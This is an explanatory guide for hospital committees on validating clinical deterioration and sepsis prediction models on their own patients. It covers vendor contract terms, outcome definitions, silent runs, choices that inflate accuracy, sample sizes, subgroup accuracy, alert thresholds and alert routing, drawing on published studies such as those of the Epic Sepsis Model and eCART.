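Many hospitals that use predictive models have not tested them on their own patients. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

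Local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. Most hospitals don't build their own models, and 79% of those using predictive models got at least some from their electronic health record vendor.

ONC's own analysis of the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), is more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and that 82% of those hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Use still varied widely, from 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems to only 37% of independent ones.

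Hospitals reported both sets of figures themselves, and the figures cover all predictive models, including those for billing and scheduling. A hospital could report that it had evaluated a model whether it looked at 20 alerts or analyzed a full year of admissions. A committee that inherits a model marked "locally validated" should ask for the number of deteriorating patients in the test, the dates and the model version.

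The survey findings also indicate that the loss of the model cards is likely to affect independent hospitals that have thin margins and use their electronic health record vendor's model, because they have the least capacity to replace the vendor's disclosures with their own tests. Such a hospital may be able to use results from a larger hospital with the same record software, but differences in patients and practices limit how far it can trust those results.

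### Terms to put in the contract

Without a federal disclosure rule, a hospital's right to information depends largely on its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update. These attributes cover only the documents, so the contract also needs terms for the deterioration model's daily operation. The periods below are starting points for negotiation, not legal requirements.

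| Subject | What to require | What to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | All 31 attributes for the exact version installed, with a reason for any gap; the full labeling if the FDA has cleared the model | A brochure, or documents "available on request" |
| Data access | Every score, with its time, inputs, model version and threshold, in a form that the hospital can export; the right to publish its findings | Monthly totals of alerts |
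| Update notices | 60 days' warning of changes to the model, its inputs or default threshold; both versions compared on the hospital's patients; the right to delay | Release notes after the change |
| Monitoring duties | Who measures what, how often, and which result requires action; prompt notice of faults found at other hospitals | A promise to "monitor performance" |
| Right to switch off | Hospital staff can stop alerts and hide scores at any hour, without a penalty or loss of other software; the hospital keeps its data | A support ticket that the vendor answers in office hours |

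The data access term should cover scores that triggered no alert. With only the alerts, a hospital can calculate PPV, but it cannot study the patients the model missed or work out how a lower threshold would have performed. The log should also show which data were available to the model when it produced each score. If a laboratory result reached the record at noon, an analysis that treats it as available at ten will make the model look better than it was.

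The committee needs notice of updates because even a small change to a model can greatly change staff workload. In the earlier example of 1,000 admissions, the model flagged 120 patients, 24 of whom deteriorated. Suppose a new version flags 180 patients, 26 of whom deteriorate. It catches two more deteriorating patients but adds 58 false alerts, which take about 19 hours of staff time at 20 minutes each. Some hospitals would accept the extra work, and others would raise the threshold. With 60 days' notice, the committee can decide before nurses start receiving the additional alerts. If a cleared model has a predetermined change control plan, the contract should also require notice of changes made under that plan.

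The contract should set out monitoring duties in numbers so that the hospital can enforce them. For example, it could require the vendor to report sensitivity and positive predictive value every three months, and both parties to meet within 10 days if sensitivity falls below 50%. It should also name who pays for the analysis and who supplies the outcomes, since the vendor may not know which patients went to intensive care.

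The right to switch off alerts is useful only if staff know how to do it and what to do next. Before approving the alerts, the committee should ask to see someone turn them off in a test system. It should also confirm that nurses will keep up their routine NEWS observations, so that the ward can still monitor patients when the alerts are off.

A hospital that gets its model as part of its record software may have no separate contract to negotiate. It can raise these terms when the main contract comes up for renewal, preferably together with other customers of the same vendor. If the vendor will not provide score logs or warn of updates, the committee can restrict the model to a silent run or leave it off.

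## Testing accuracy on the hospital's own patients

To test a model's accuracy, a hospital has to define the event the model should predict, connect the model to the hospital's own data, try it on past admissions, and then run it silently on current patients. A poor definition or a broken data link makes the results worthless, however many patients the test includes.

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients can take a year. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, checked the output of Duke University Hospital's deterioration model on live data throughout 2024, and the model went into use on May 28, 2025.

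### Define the outcome and the time window

The definition must specify which events count, when each happened and how far ahead the model may predict it. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with pneumonia decides at six in the evening that she needs intensive care, and a bed opens at eight. An alert at seven comes an hour before the transfer but an hour after the decision. Edelson and colleagues timed each transfer by the last vital sign recorded on the ward. A hospital can do better by using the time of the transfer order. It should also leave out planned transfers, such as a booked intensive care bed after surgery, which Churpek and colleagues could not separate from unexpected ones.

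Duke's model predicts deterioration within 12 hours, and eCART within 24. A longer window makes each alert more likely to be right. Wong and colleagues found that staff using the second Epic Sepsis Model would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores, depending on the health system, to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. When the window was the whole stay, the number was 4 to 8.

Sepsis also has several competing definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second Epic Sepsis Model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. They tested its predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against three definitions, using the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for each.

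| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1, for Medicare quality reports | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A hospital should write down its definition before seeing results like those in this table. Otherwise, it could choose the definition that gives the figure it prefers, such as an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11%.

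The official onset time may also be later than when the patient needed help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore alert staff four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

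The outcome used in the test must also match the decision that staff will make with the score. Some clinicians use the Epic Deterioration Index to decide when to discuss end-of-life care. Leung, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients*, tested how well the index predicted deaths within 48 hours of moving to intensive care, and found an AUROC of only 0.66. This is a good reason to test the index before using it to time end-of-life discussions, though it doesn't show how well the index detects deterioration on a ward.

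### Map the inputs

Each of the model's inputs needs a matching field in the hospital's records, with the same meaning and units. The woman with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.3°C, which is 100.9°F. If the hospital sends the Fahrenheit value to a model that expects Celsius, a rule for removing impossible values may delete the reading. The model then treats her temperature as missing and predicts her risk without accounting for her fever.

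The test also needs a rule for missing data. Dutta and colleagues treated a blank oxygen field as room air and left other missing values for the model to handle. The oxygen rule is sensible if nurses record oxygen whenever they give it, but on a ward where they often forget, it would make sick patients look healthier than they are.

Recording habits can affect accuracy even when the mapping is correct. In Churpek and colleagues' test of eCARTv5, the largest of the three health systems had more gaps in its breathing-rate trends and in a nursing score for the risk of pressure sores. Across 930,008 past admissions at that system, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.861 and 0.872 at the other two. An older, simpler version of eCART scored slightly higher at the largest system, at 0.812, although the study reports that the new version did better at every individual hospital. The gaps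 may have lowered eCARTv5's accuracy, since eCART relies heavily on breathing rates, but there may be another cause.

The hospital can catch most of these faults with two checks. It can compare the share of missing values for each input with the developer's figures, and staff can compare a sample of charts with the data the model received. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their data queries and sepsis definitions against 35 randomly chosen records. A sample that size will reveal a unit error that affects every patient but could easily miss a fault on one small ward.

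### Test on past records

A hospital can first test the model quickly on past admissions, because their outcomes are already known. If the vendor or hospital has tuned the model on local records, the test must use records that were not used for tuning. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. Testing on later patients is better than setting aside a random share of patients from the training months, because in practice the model will always be used on patients admitted after its training data was collected.

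The hospital should also calculate NEWS for the same patients. Edelson and colleagues recommend it as the standard comparison because it is public, performs well and has two established thresholds. They suggest setting the model's lower threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5 and its upper threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS of 7, then comparing the model's PPVs with those of NEWS. If the model isn't clearly better, the hospital can stop before spending months on a silent run.

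### Run it silently

Stored records differ from the data that a live model receives because nurses enter some vital signs late and backdate them, and laboratories correct results. Churpek and colleagues compared the scores eCART produced live during 162,335 admissions with scores they calculated afterward from stored data. The live system produced 12% more scores, and their average was 53 instead of 49. The AUROC was slightly lower live (0.817) than afterward (0.825), but a higher average score can mean more alerts than the stored data suggested.

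A silent run also prevents alerts from affecting the outcomes used to measure accuracy. Once staff act on alerts, some flagged patients recover on the ward, and their alerts look like false alarms. With sepsis, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help turn a doubtful case into a "correct" prediction. Wong and colleagues collected their data with the alerts switched on because the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts. They acknowledge that this may have inflated accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change when the new model was introduced.

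Duke's model covers intermediate and stepdown units, whose patients are sicker than those on ordinary wards. It recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. DIHI describes the results from 2024 as strong, but Duke did not rely on one hospital's test for the others. At Duke Regional Hospital, the model logged 119 notifications from January to March 2026, before it went into use there. Staff are comparing these notifications with nurse consultations, rapid response calls, cardiac arrests, intensive care transfers and deaths, and will then set thresholds for that hospital alone.

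The test should run until enough patients have deteriorated to measure the model's accuracy, which may take longer than the schedule allows. During the test, someone should read the charts of patients whose deterioration the model missed. If ten misses have the same cause, such as laboratory results reaching the model late, the hospital may be able to fix a problem that an overall accuracy percentage would not reveal.

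### Choices that inflate the results

**Mixing scores and admissions.** Neither counting by score nor counting by admission always gives the more favorable results. The figures below come from Edelson and colleagues' data for eCART at a threshold of 94. The per-score column counts deterioration within 24 hours, and the per-admission column counts any alert before the first deterioration.

| | Per score | Per admission |
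|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.3% | 20.3% |
| Sensitivity | 52% | 84% |
| Specificity | 97% | 83% |
| PPV | 17% | 19% |

Counting each score separately makes alerts look rare and specificity high. Counting by admission raises sensitivity, because one high score at any point is enough to count the deterioration as detected. A brochure that claimed 84% sensitivity and 97% specificity would be combining the sensitivity counted by admission with the specificity counted by score.

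The AUROC is usually higher when calculated by admission than by individual prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the second Epic Sepsis Model silently on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% by admission, but they fell to 0.62 and 4% by individual prediction. A PPV of 4% means 24 false alerts for every true one.

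They blame how the usual method picks one score to represent each stay. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms weren't counted. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole visit, but half of those visits lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

The fall at Tufts was unusually large. Counting each prediction separately, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight. Both studies tested versions of the model tuned to local patients, while Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which is harder than comparing a new arrival with someone in their second week. A hospital should report results both by admission and by prediction, since the first shows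 how many patients the model would catch and the second is closer to what nurses would experience.

**Counting predictions made after treatment began can overstate how useful the model is.** Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics for the woman with pneumonia at one o'clock, the model flags her at three, and she meets the sepsis definition at five. The test would credit the model with two hours' warning, even though the doctor had acted on the suspected infection two hours before the flag. The problem is worse if the model uses antibiotics as an input, because it is then partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis.

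Using billing codes as the outcome can distort a test of a sepsis model. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and coding practices differ between departments. The codes also tend to capture the sepsis that clinicians recognized, so a patient whose sepsis they missed may be counted as not having it. Dutta and colleagues cite two tests of the first Epic Sepsis Model. The AUROC was 0.83 in the test that used diagnosis codes and 0.63 in the one that used clinical criteria. The hospitals differed too, so the codes may not explain the whole gap.

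**Including easy patients.** At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Most of them clearly did not have sepsis, so a sepsis model could easily rank them below septic patients. The model's AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants a ward alert should test it on ward patients only.

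Excluding patients can have a similar effect. The second Epic Sepsis Model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis from the analysis. If the excluded patients got no useful warning, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means the model detected about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

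### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan and since

The best-known local test of a deterioration model involved several of these problems. Epic used billing codes as the outcome when it built the first version of its sepsis model, and defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan evaluated the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, excluded scores that came too late to count as predictions, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

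According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, or about 6,900. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

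A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. The researchers used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using an earlier cutoff each time.

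| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Part of the drop is probably unavoidable, since any model has less data early in a stay. But hospitals install sepsis alerts mainly to find patients whom staff have not yet noticed, and this alert was useless for those patients at Michigan.

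The first version also performed poorly at other hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled results from 922,754 encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

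The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses gradient-boosted trees instead of a regression formula with fixed weights, defines sepsis by Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital train the model on its own records. In Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 encounters at four health systems, the new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. When they moved the cutoff earlier, counting only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found that most such cutoffs reduced the AUROC little or not at all, but their AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

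The Michigan results no longer apply to Epic's current product, but they still apply to the first version. Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organizations were running that version, compared with 95 on the second. A hospital should find out which version it has. If it has the second, it should also ask what treatment data the model uses, because Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among its inputs.

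### Six scores on the same patients

A hospital choosing between products needs them tested on the same patients. The largest such test for general deterioration is by Edelson and colleagues, who compared three commercial models with NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) on 362,926 admissions to the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. For each tool, they chose a moderate threshold whose sensitivity, calculated across individual scores, was as close as possible to that of a NEWS of 5. The PPVs below are calculated from their counts of admissions.

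| Score and threshold | AUROC | Admissions flagged | Deteriorating patients flagged | PPV per admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 19.0% |
| NEWS2, 6 | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% | 12.8% |
| NEWS, 5 | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 12.2% |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% | 15.5% |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 11.3% |
| MEWS, 3 | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% | 10.5% |

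eCART did best. Per 1,000 admissions, it would have flagged 203 patients to catch about 39 of the 46 who deteriorated, while NEWS would have flagged 318 to catch the same number. That is 115 fewer patients to assess.

NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, did better than two commercial products. It had a higher AUROC than the Epic Deterioration Index at all seven campuses. NEWS and the Rothman Index had practically equal AUROCs, and the Rothman Index was ahead at three campuses. But with thresholds matched by score, NEWS had the higher PPV, at 9.5% against 6.9%.

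The authors had a stake in the result. Four of the nine, including Edelson and Churpek, also wrote the study that introduced eCARTv5, and the paper's affiliations include AgileMD, which sells it. eCART's developers also trained it to predict the same outcome this study measured, death on the ward or transfer to intensive care. The researchers calculated eCART scores afterward from stored data but used live scores from the Epic and Rothman products. That could have helped eCART, though in Churpek and colleagues' comparison of live and stored data the advantage was only 0.008, far less than eCART's lead here. None of this explains why NEWS beat the Epic index, since the authors do not sell NEWS.

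Earlier studies do not all agree about Epic's index. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that it appeared to outperform NEWS in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt team counted rapid response calls as deterioration, and staff who could see the Epic score may have made some of those calls because of it, which would have favored Epic's index over NEWS. In the meta-analysis of Epic's tools, the index's pooled AUROC was 0.79, close to the figure at Yale.

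Churpek and colleagues compared eCARTv5 with NEWS on a larger scale, using the nearly two million admissions used for eCART's FDA clearance. The admissions came from 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. None of these hospitals had supplied training data, which came from Illinois. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834 on past admissions and 0.828 on new ones, compared with 0.766 and 0.767 for NEWS. These results support the result at Yale but are not independent of it, because eCART's developers ran both studies and some of the same hospitals probably took part in both.

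eCART and the Epic index both have lower AUROCs in this study than at Yale, where the researchers repeatedly drew one random score per admission instead of using every score. Comparing eCART's 0.834 from this study with the Epic index's 0.808 from Yale would therefore understate eCART's lead. AUROCs are comparable only within a study that evaluates every model the same way.

No published comparison shows how these scores would rank at a particular hospital. Edelson and colleagues also could not tell how often staff had already recognized that a patient was deteriorating. Kamran and colleagues' method would help a hospital check this.

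### How many patients the test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who deteriorate, not the number admitted. The approximate margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated sensitivity and n is the number of deteriorating patients. If 100 patients deteriorate and the estimated sensitivity is 60%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

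If 4% of admissions end in deterioration, the hospital needs 2,500 admissions to observe 100 events. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many admissions.

| Goal | Deteriorating patients | Admissions at a 4% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity within 10 points | 100 | 2,500 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points | 370 | 9,200 |
| Sensitivity within 10 points for a group that makes up 12% of patients | 100 in that group | 21,000 |
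| An 80% chance of detecting that the model catches 50% in that group and 60% in the rest | 220 in that group | 46,000 |

Estimating PPV takes fewer admissions, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of flagged patients. If the model flags 12% of 2,500 admissions, the hospital has 300 alerts to check. A PPV of 20% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

These figures count each patient once, however many scores the patient has. If a test has 200,000 scores but only 100 deteriorating patients, an analysis that treats every score as separate evidence will give a margin of error that is far too narrow.

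### Accuracy in subgroups

A test large enough to measure accuracy across the whole hospital is usually too small to measure it for minority groups. In the example of 2,500 admissions, a group that makes up 12% of patients has about 12 of the 100 events, so the margin of error for the model's sensitivity in that group is 28 percentage points.

Accuracy is harder to estimate precisely when events are rare. In *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022) collected ten years of data on 19,611 obstetric patients at the University of Chicago, of whom only 43 died or went to intensive care. They reported an AUROC of 0.86 for eCART, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.87. That interval treats each score, rather than each patient, as a separate observation. A standard approximation based on the 43 women who died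 or went to intensive care gives an interval of about 0.79 to 0.93.

At Mass General Brigham, only one of the 1,397 patients who entered the hospital through obstetrics had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, and only one had it under the surveillance definition. The AUROC was 0.80 for one definition and 0.04 for the other. Software will calculate an AUROC even when only one patient has sepsis, so a reviewer should always ask for the number of events beside each subgroup result.

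The choice of measure can change which group appears worse served. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model had a higher AUROC for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75), but at the alert threshold it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. Younger patients had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the threshold. The younger group had only 54 cases, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

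Churpek and colleagues report AUROCs for eCARTv5 that range from 0.81 in patients with heart failure to 0.91 in obstetric patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the sepsis rate. Both audits rely mainly on AUROCs, and readers cannot tell from an AUROC whether a single threshold misses more patients in one group than in another. A hospital should therefore calculate sensitivity and PPV for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

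### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 1,500 admissions a year and a 4% deterioration rate has 60 events annually, so a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Many small hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere and will have fewer events. With only 10 events, a model could flag every patient who deteriorates and still have a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

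The most useful step is to pool results with similar hospitals. The hospitals must run the same version of the model and use the same outcome definition, and each should check its own results in case one site is very different. In the Mass General Brigham study, two small rural hospitals together had 102 cases of Sepsis-3 in less than six months, enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.89 with an interval of 0.86 to 0.92.

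A small hospital can also test accuracy on several years of past records, if its equipment and record system have not changed much, and use the silent run to check that live data arrive correctly. Neither this check nor counting the alerts requires any patients to deteriorate, and the alert count shows within weeks whether the workload is near what the vendor predicted.

Death and intensive care transfer were so rare that Arnolds and colleagues added new infections as a second outcome, which gave them 88 more events. A hospital could add rapid response calls in the same way, provided that no score shown to staff influences the calls. It should report the two outcomes separately, since a model that predicts calls well may still miss deaths.

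A small hospital should not borrow another hospital's threshold. In Wong and colleagues' study, the score that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Each site had tuned the model to its own patients, which may account for some of the difference, but a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss most of its septic patients without knowing it. For subgroups, the committee may have to record that the hospital had too few events to judge the model's accuracy, along with the pooled results and a date for checking again.

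## Setting the alert threshold and deciding who responds

Once a hospital knows how well a model ranks its patients, it must choose the score that triggers an alert. That choice largely determines how much time staff spend on alerts. A lower threshold catches more deteriorating patients, but it also takes nurses and doctors away from other patients more often.

### What each threshold costs in staff time

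Suppose a hospital admits 50 ward patients a day, or 18,250 a year, and has about 250 on its wards at any time. As in the earlier example, 4% of admissions end in deterioration and staff need 20 minutes to assess each alert. The hospital is considering two thresholds for the same model.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
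| Alerts per 1,000 admissions | 120 | 45 |
| Deteriorating patients flagged, of 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Deteriorating patients missed, of 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Alerts per patient detected | 5 | 2.8 |
| Alerts per day | 6 | 2.2 |
| Staff time per day | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Patients missed per year | 292 | 438 |

Each extra detection takes more alerts and staff time than these averages suggest. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 75 alerts per 1,000 admissions and catches 8 more deteriorating patients, which works out to 9.4 alerts, or about three hours of staff time, per additional patient. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* gives a similar figure for a 24-bed geriatric ward. If a single extreme vital sign also triggered an alert there, staff would get about 14 more alerts for each additional event detected, and 13 of them would be false.

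*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends measuring benefit by sensitivity instead of the AUROC. It suggests measuring burden by PPV, the alert rate and the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one event.

### Repeat alerts

The table counts each patient once, but a patient who stays above the threshold can set off an alert with every new reading. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues calculated the effect at a large hospital in Birmingham, England, where staff recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day (*Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, 2022).

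| What triggers an alert at a NEWS2 of 5 or more | Alerts per 100 patients per day | Full-time clinicians per 100 occupied beds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first score of the day | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| The highest score of the day | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| Every score | 37.6 | 7.8 |

If every score counted, the 250-patient hospital would get 94 alerts a day. Answering them would take about 20 full-time clinicians, assuming an hour per review. Around this threshold, raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points to catch more patients would double the number of alerts.

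Machine learning models have the same problem. eCART's maker scales its score by specificity, so a threshold of 93 flags about 7% of the readings that are not followed by an event. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, 1.56 million scores reached 93 during 205,946 new hospitalizations, or 7.6 per stay. At that rate, a hospital with 50 admissions a day would send about 380 alerts a day if each of those scores triggered one.

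Hospitals therefore need rules that suppress repeats. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*, describe the rules for CHARTwatch, a deterioration model at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto:

- After an alert, the system sends no more for that patient for 48 hours.
- It then sends another only if the patient has dropped out of the high-risk group and returned to it.
- It sends none in the first 24 hours after a patient leaves intensive care, because the critical care team is already following that patient.
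- It stops after a patient's fifth alert, a rule the hospital added when a few patients generated a very large number.

With the first three rules in force for most of the period, staff received an average of 2.6 alerts a day for about 84 patients. But suppressing repeat alerts can hide a second deterioration. If the woman with pneumonia triggered an alert at noon on Monday, recovered and then worsened on Tuesday night, the 48-hour rule would block a new page until Wednesday. CHARTwatch reduces this danger by showing every patient's current risk group on the physicians' sign-out list. A hospital could also allow a new page within the 48 hours if a patient moves into a higher risk tier.

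### Choosing the threshold

The safest way to set a threshold is to start from the number of alerts that staff can answer properly. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams et al., 2016) describes how Kaiser Permanente did this before piloting its Advance Alert Monitor at two California hospitals. Clinicians agreed on a threshold of 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours. At that threshold, the system caught only about a quarter of cases, but staff had to evaluate just 10 to 12 patients for each case it caught.

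In Toronto, clinicians asked for two false alerts per true one, and the developers chose a threshold that gave a PPV of 40% on past data. In use, the PPV was 27%, or nearly three false alerts per true one. A hospital that sets a threshold from past records should therefore leave some spare capacity to handle extra false alerts.

Stanford set its alert threshold at an Epic Deterioration Index of 65 because sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20% at that score, according to Gallo and colleagues. A ward manager cannot work out from those two percentages alone how many alerts to expect.

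The lower threshold in the example adds about 67 false alerts per 1,000 admissions to catch 8 more patients. That threshold is worth choosing if the hospital would accept eight or nine false alerts to find one more deteriorating patient. However, an alert helps only if it changes the patient's care. If staff would have noticed 6 of those 8 patients in time anyway, the 75 extra alerts would help at most 2 patients and take more than 12 hours of staff time for each. Reviewers can use the silent run to estimate how many patients staff would have noticed anyway, by checking whether staff had already acted when each hidden alert occurred.

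A lower threshold gives staff more lead time because a worsening patient reaches it sooner. The woman with pneumonia had a NEWS of 6 at noon and 10 at one o'clock, so a threshold of 5 would give staff up to an hour more than a threshold of 7. Lead time also depends on how often scores are calculated. Kaiser's pilot calculated them every six hours, so a patient who worsened just after one calculation could wait almost six hours for the next. The pilot's two hospitals eventually ran the calculations at different times of day to suit their physicians' rounds.

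Two thresholds let a hospital match the response to the risk. eCART's defaults are 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. For example, a nurse might repeat the vital signs when a patient's score reaches 93, and the rapid response team might come when it reaches 97.

Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, tested amber and red alerts on 2,625 patients at a hospital in Wigan, England. Amber alerts caught 20% of deteriorating patients, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 45%. Red alerts caught 14%, with a PPV of 60%. A NEWS2 score of 7 or more caught 38%, but its PPV was 16%. Because red alerts alone would have missed six out of seven deteriorating patients, the developers propose using their model alongside NEWS2. When they extended the test by eight months, the PPV of red alerts fell to 39%.

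### Who receives the alert

| Recipient | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse, often with the physician | Knows the patient, can repeat the vital signs within minutes, and the hospital needs no new team | Every false alert interrupts someone caring for several other patients |
| Remote nurse who screens alerts | Filters out false alarms and checks that staff follow up | Cannot see the patient; adds a step; needs cover day and night |
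| Rapid response team | Brings critical care skills at once and does not depend on a busy ward to call | False alerts occupy the people who also answer emergencies |

Stanford alerts the nurse and physician together. Its physicians move between many units with mobile devices, while its nurses mostly stay on one unit with a computer, according to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. A joint alert gives them a reason to talk right away, when they might otherwise not talk for hours.

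In Kaiser's pilot, clinicians saw the scores in the patient's record. When Kaiser expanded to 21 hospitals, it removed the scores from bedside clinicians' screens, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020). A remote nurse now reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who consults the physician. The remote nurse later checks that the response met Kaiser's standards. Kaiser Permanente (2020) says this arrangement spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

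The program handles about 16,000 alerts a year, or 44 a day across all the hospitals and about two a day at each. A single hospital would struggle to justify paying a nurse around the clock to screen two alerts a day, so this design suits large systems or groups of hospitals that share the cost. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, says the remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse "as needed", so some alerts may lead to only a chart review. A hospital that copies the design should regularly check what happened to those patients.

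Sending alerts straight to the rapid response team avoids delays on the ward but increases the team's work. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it automated these notifications. Notifications rose from 405 among 2,139 patients to 524 among 2,263, or about a fifth more per patient.

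A short check before the full team responds can limit the extra work. *Assessing Clinical Impressions of Early Warning Score Integration* (Tran, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for the Ottawa Hospital in which the team's nurse first calls or visits the ward. If a loose sensor caused the alert, that nurse and the ward nurse fix it. The team starts a formal call only if the patient seems to be deteriorating.

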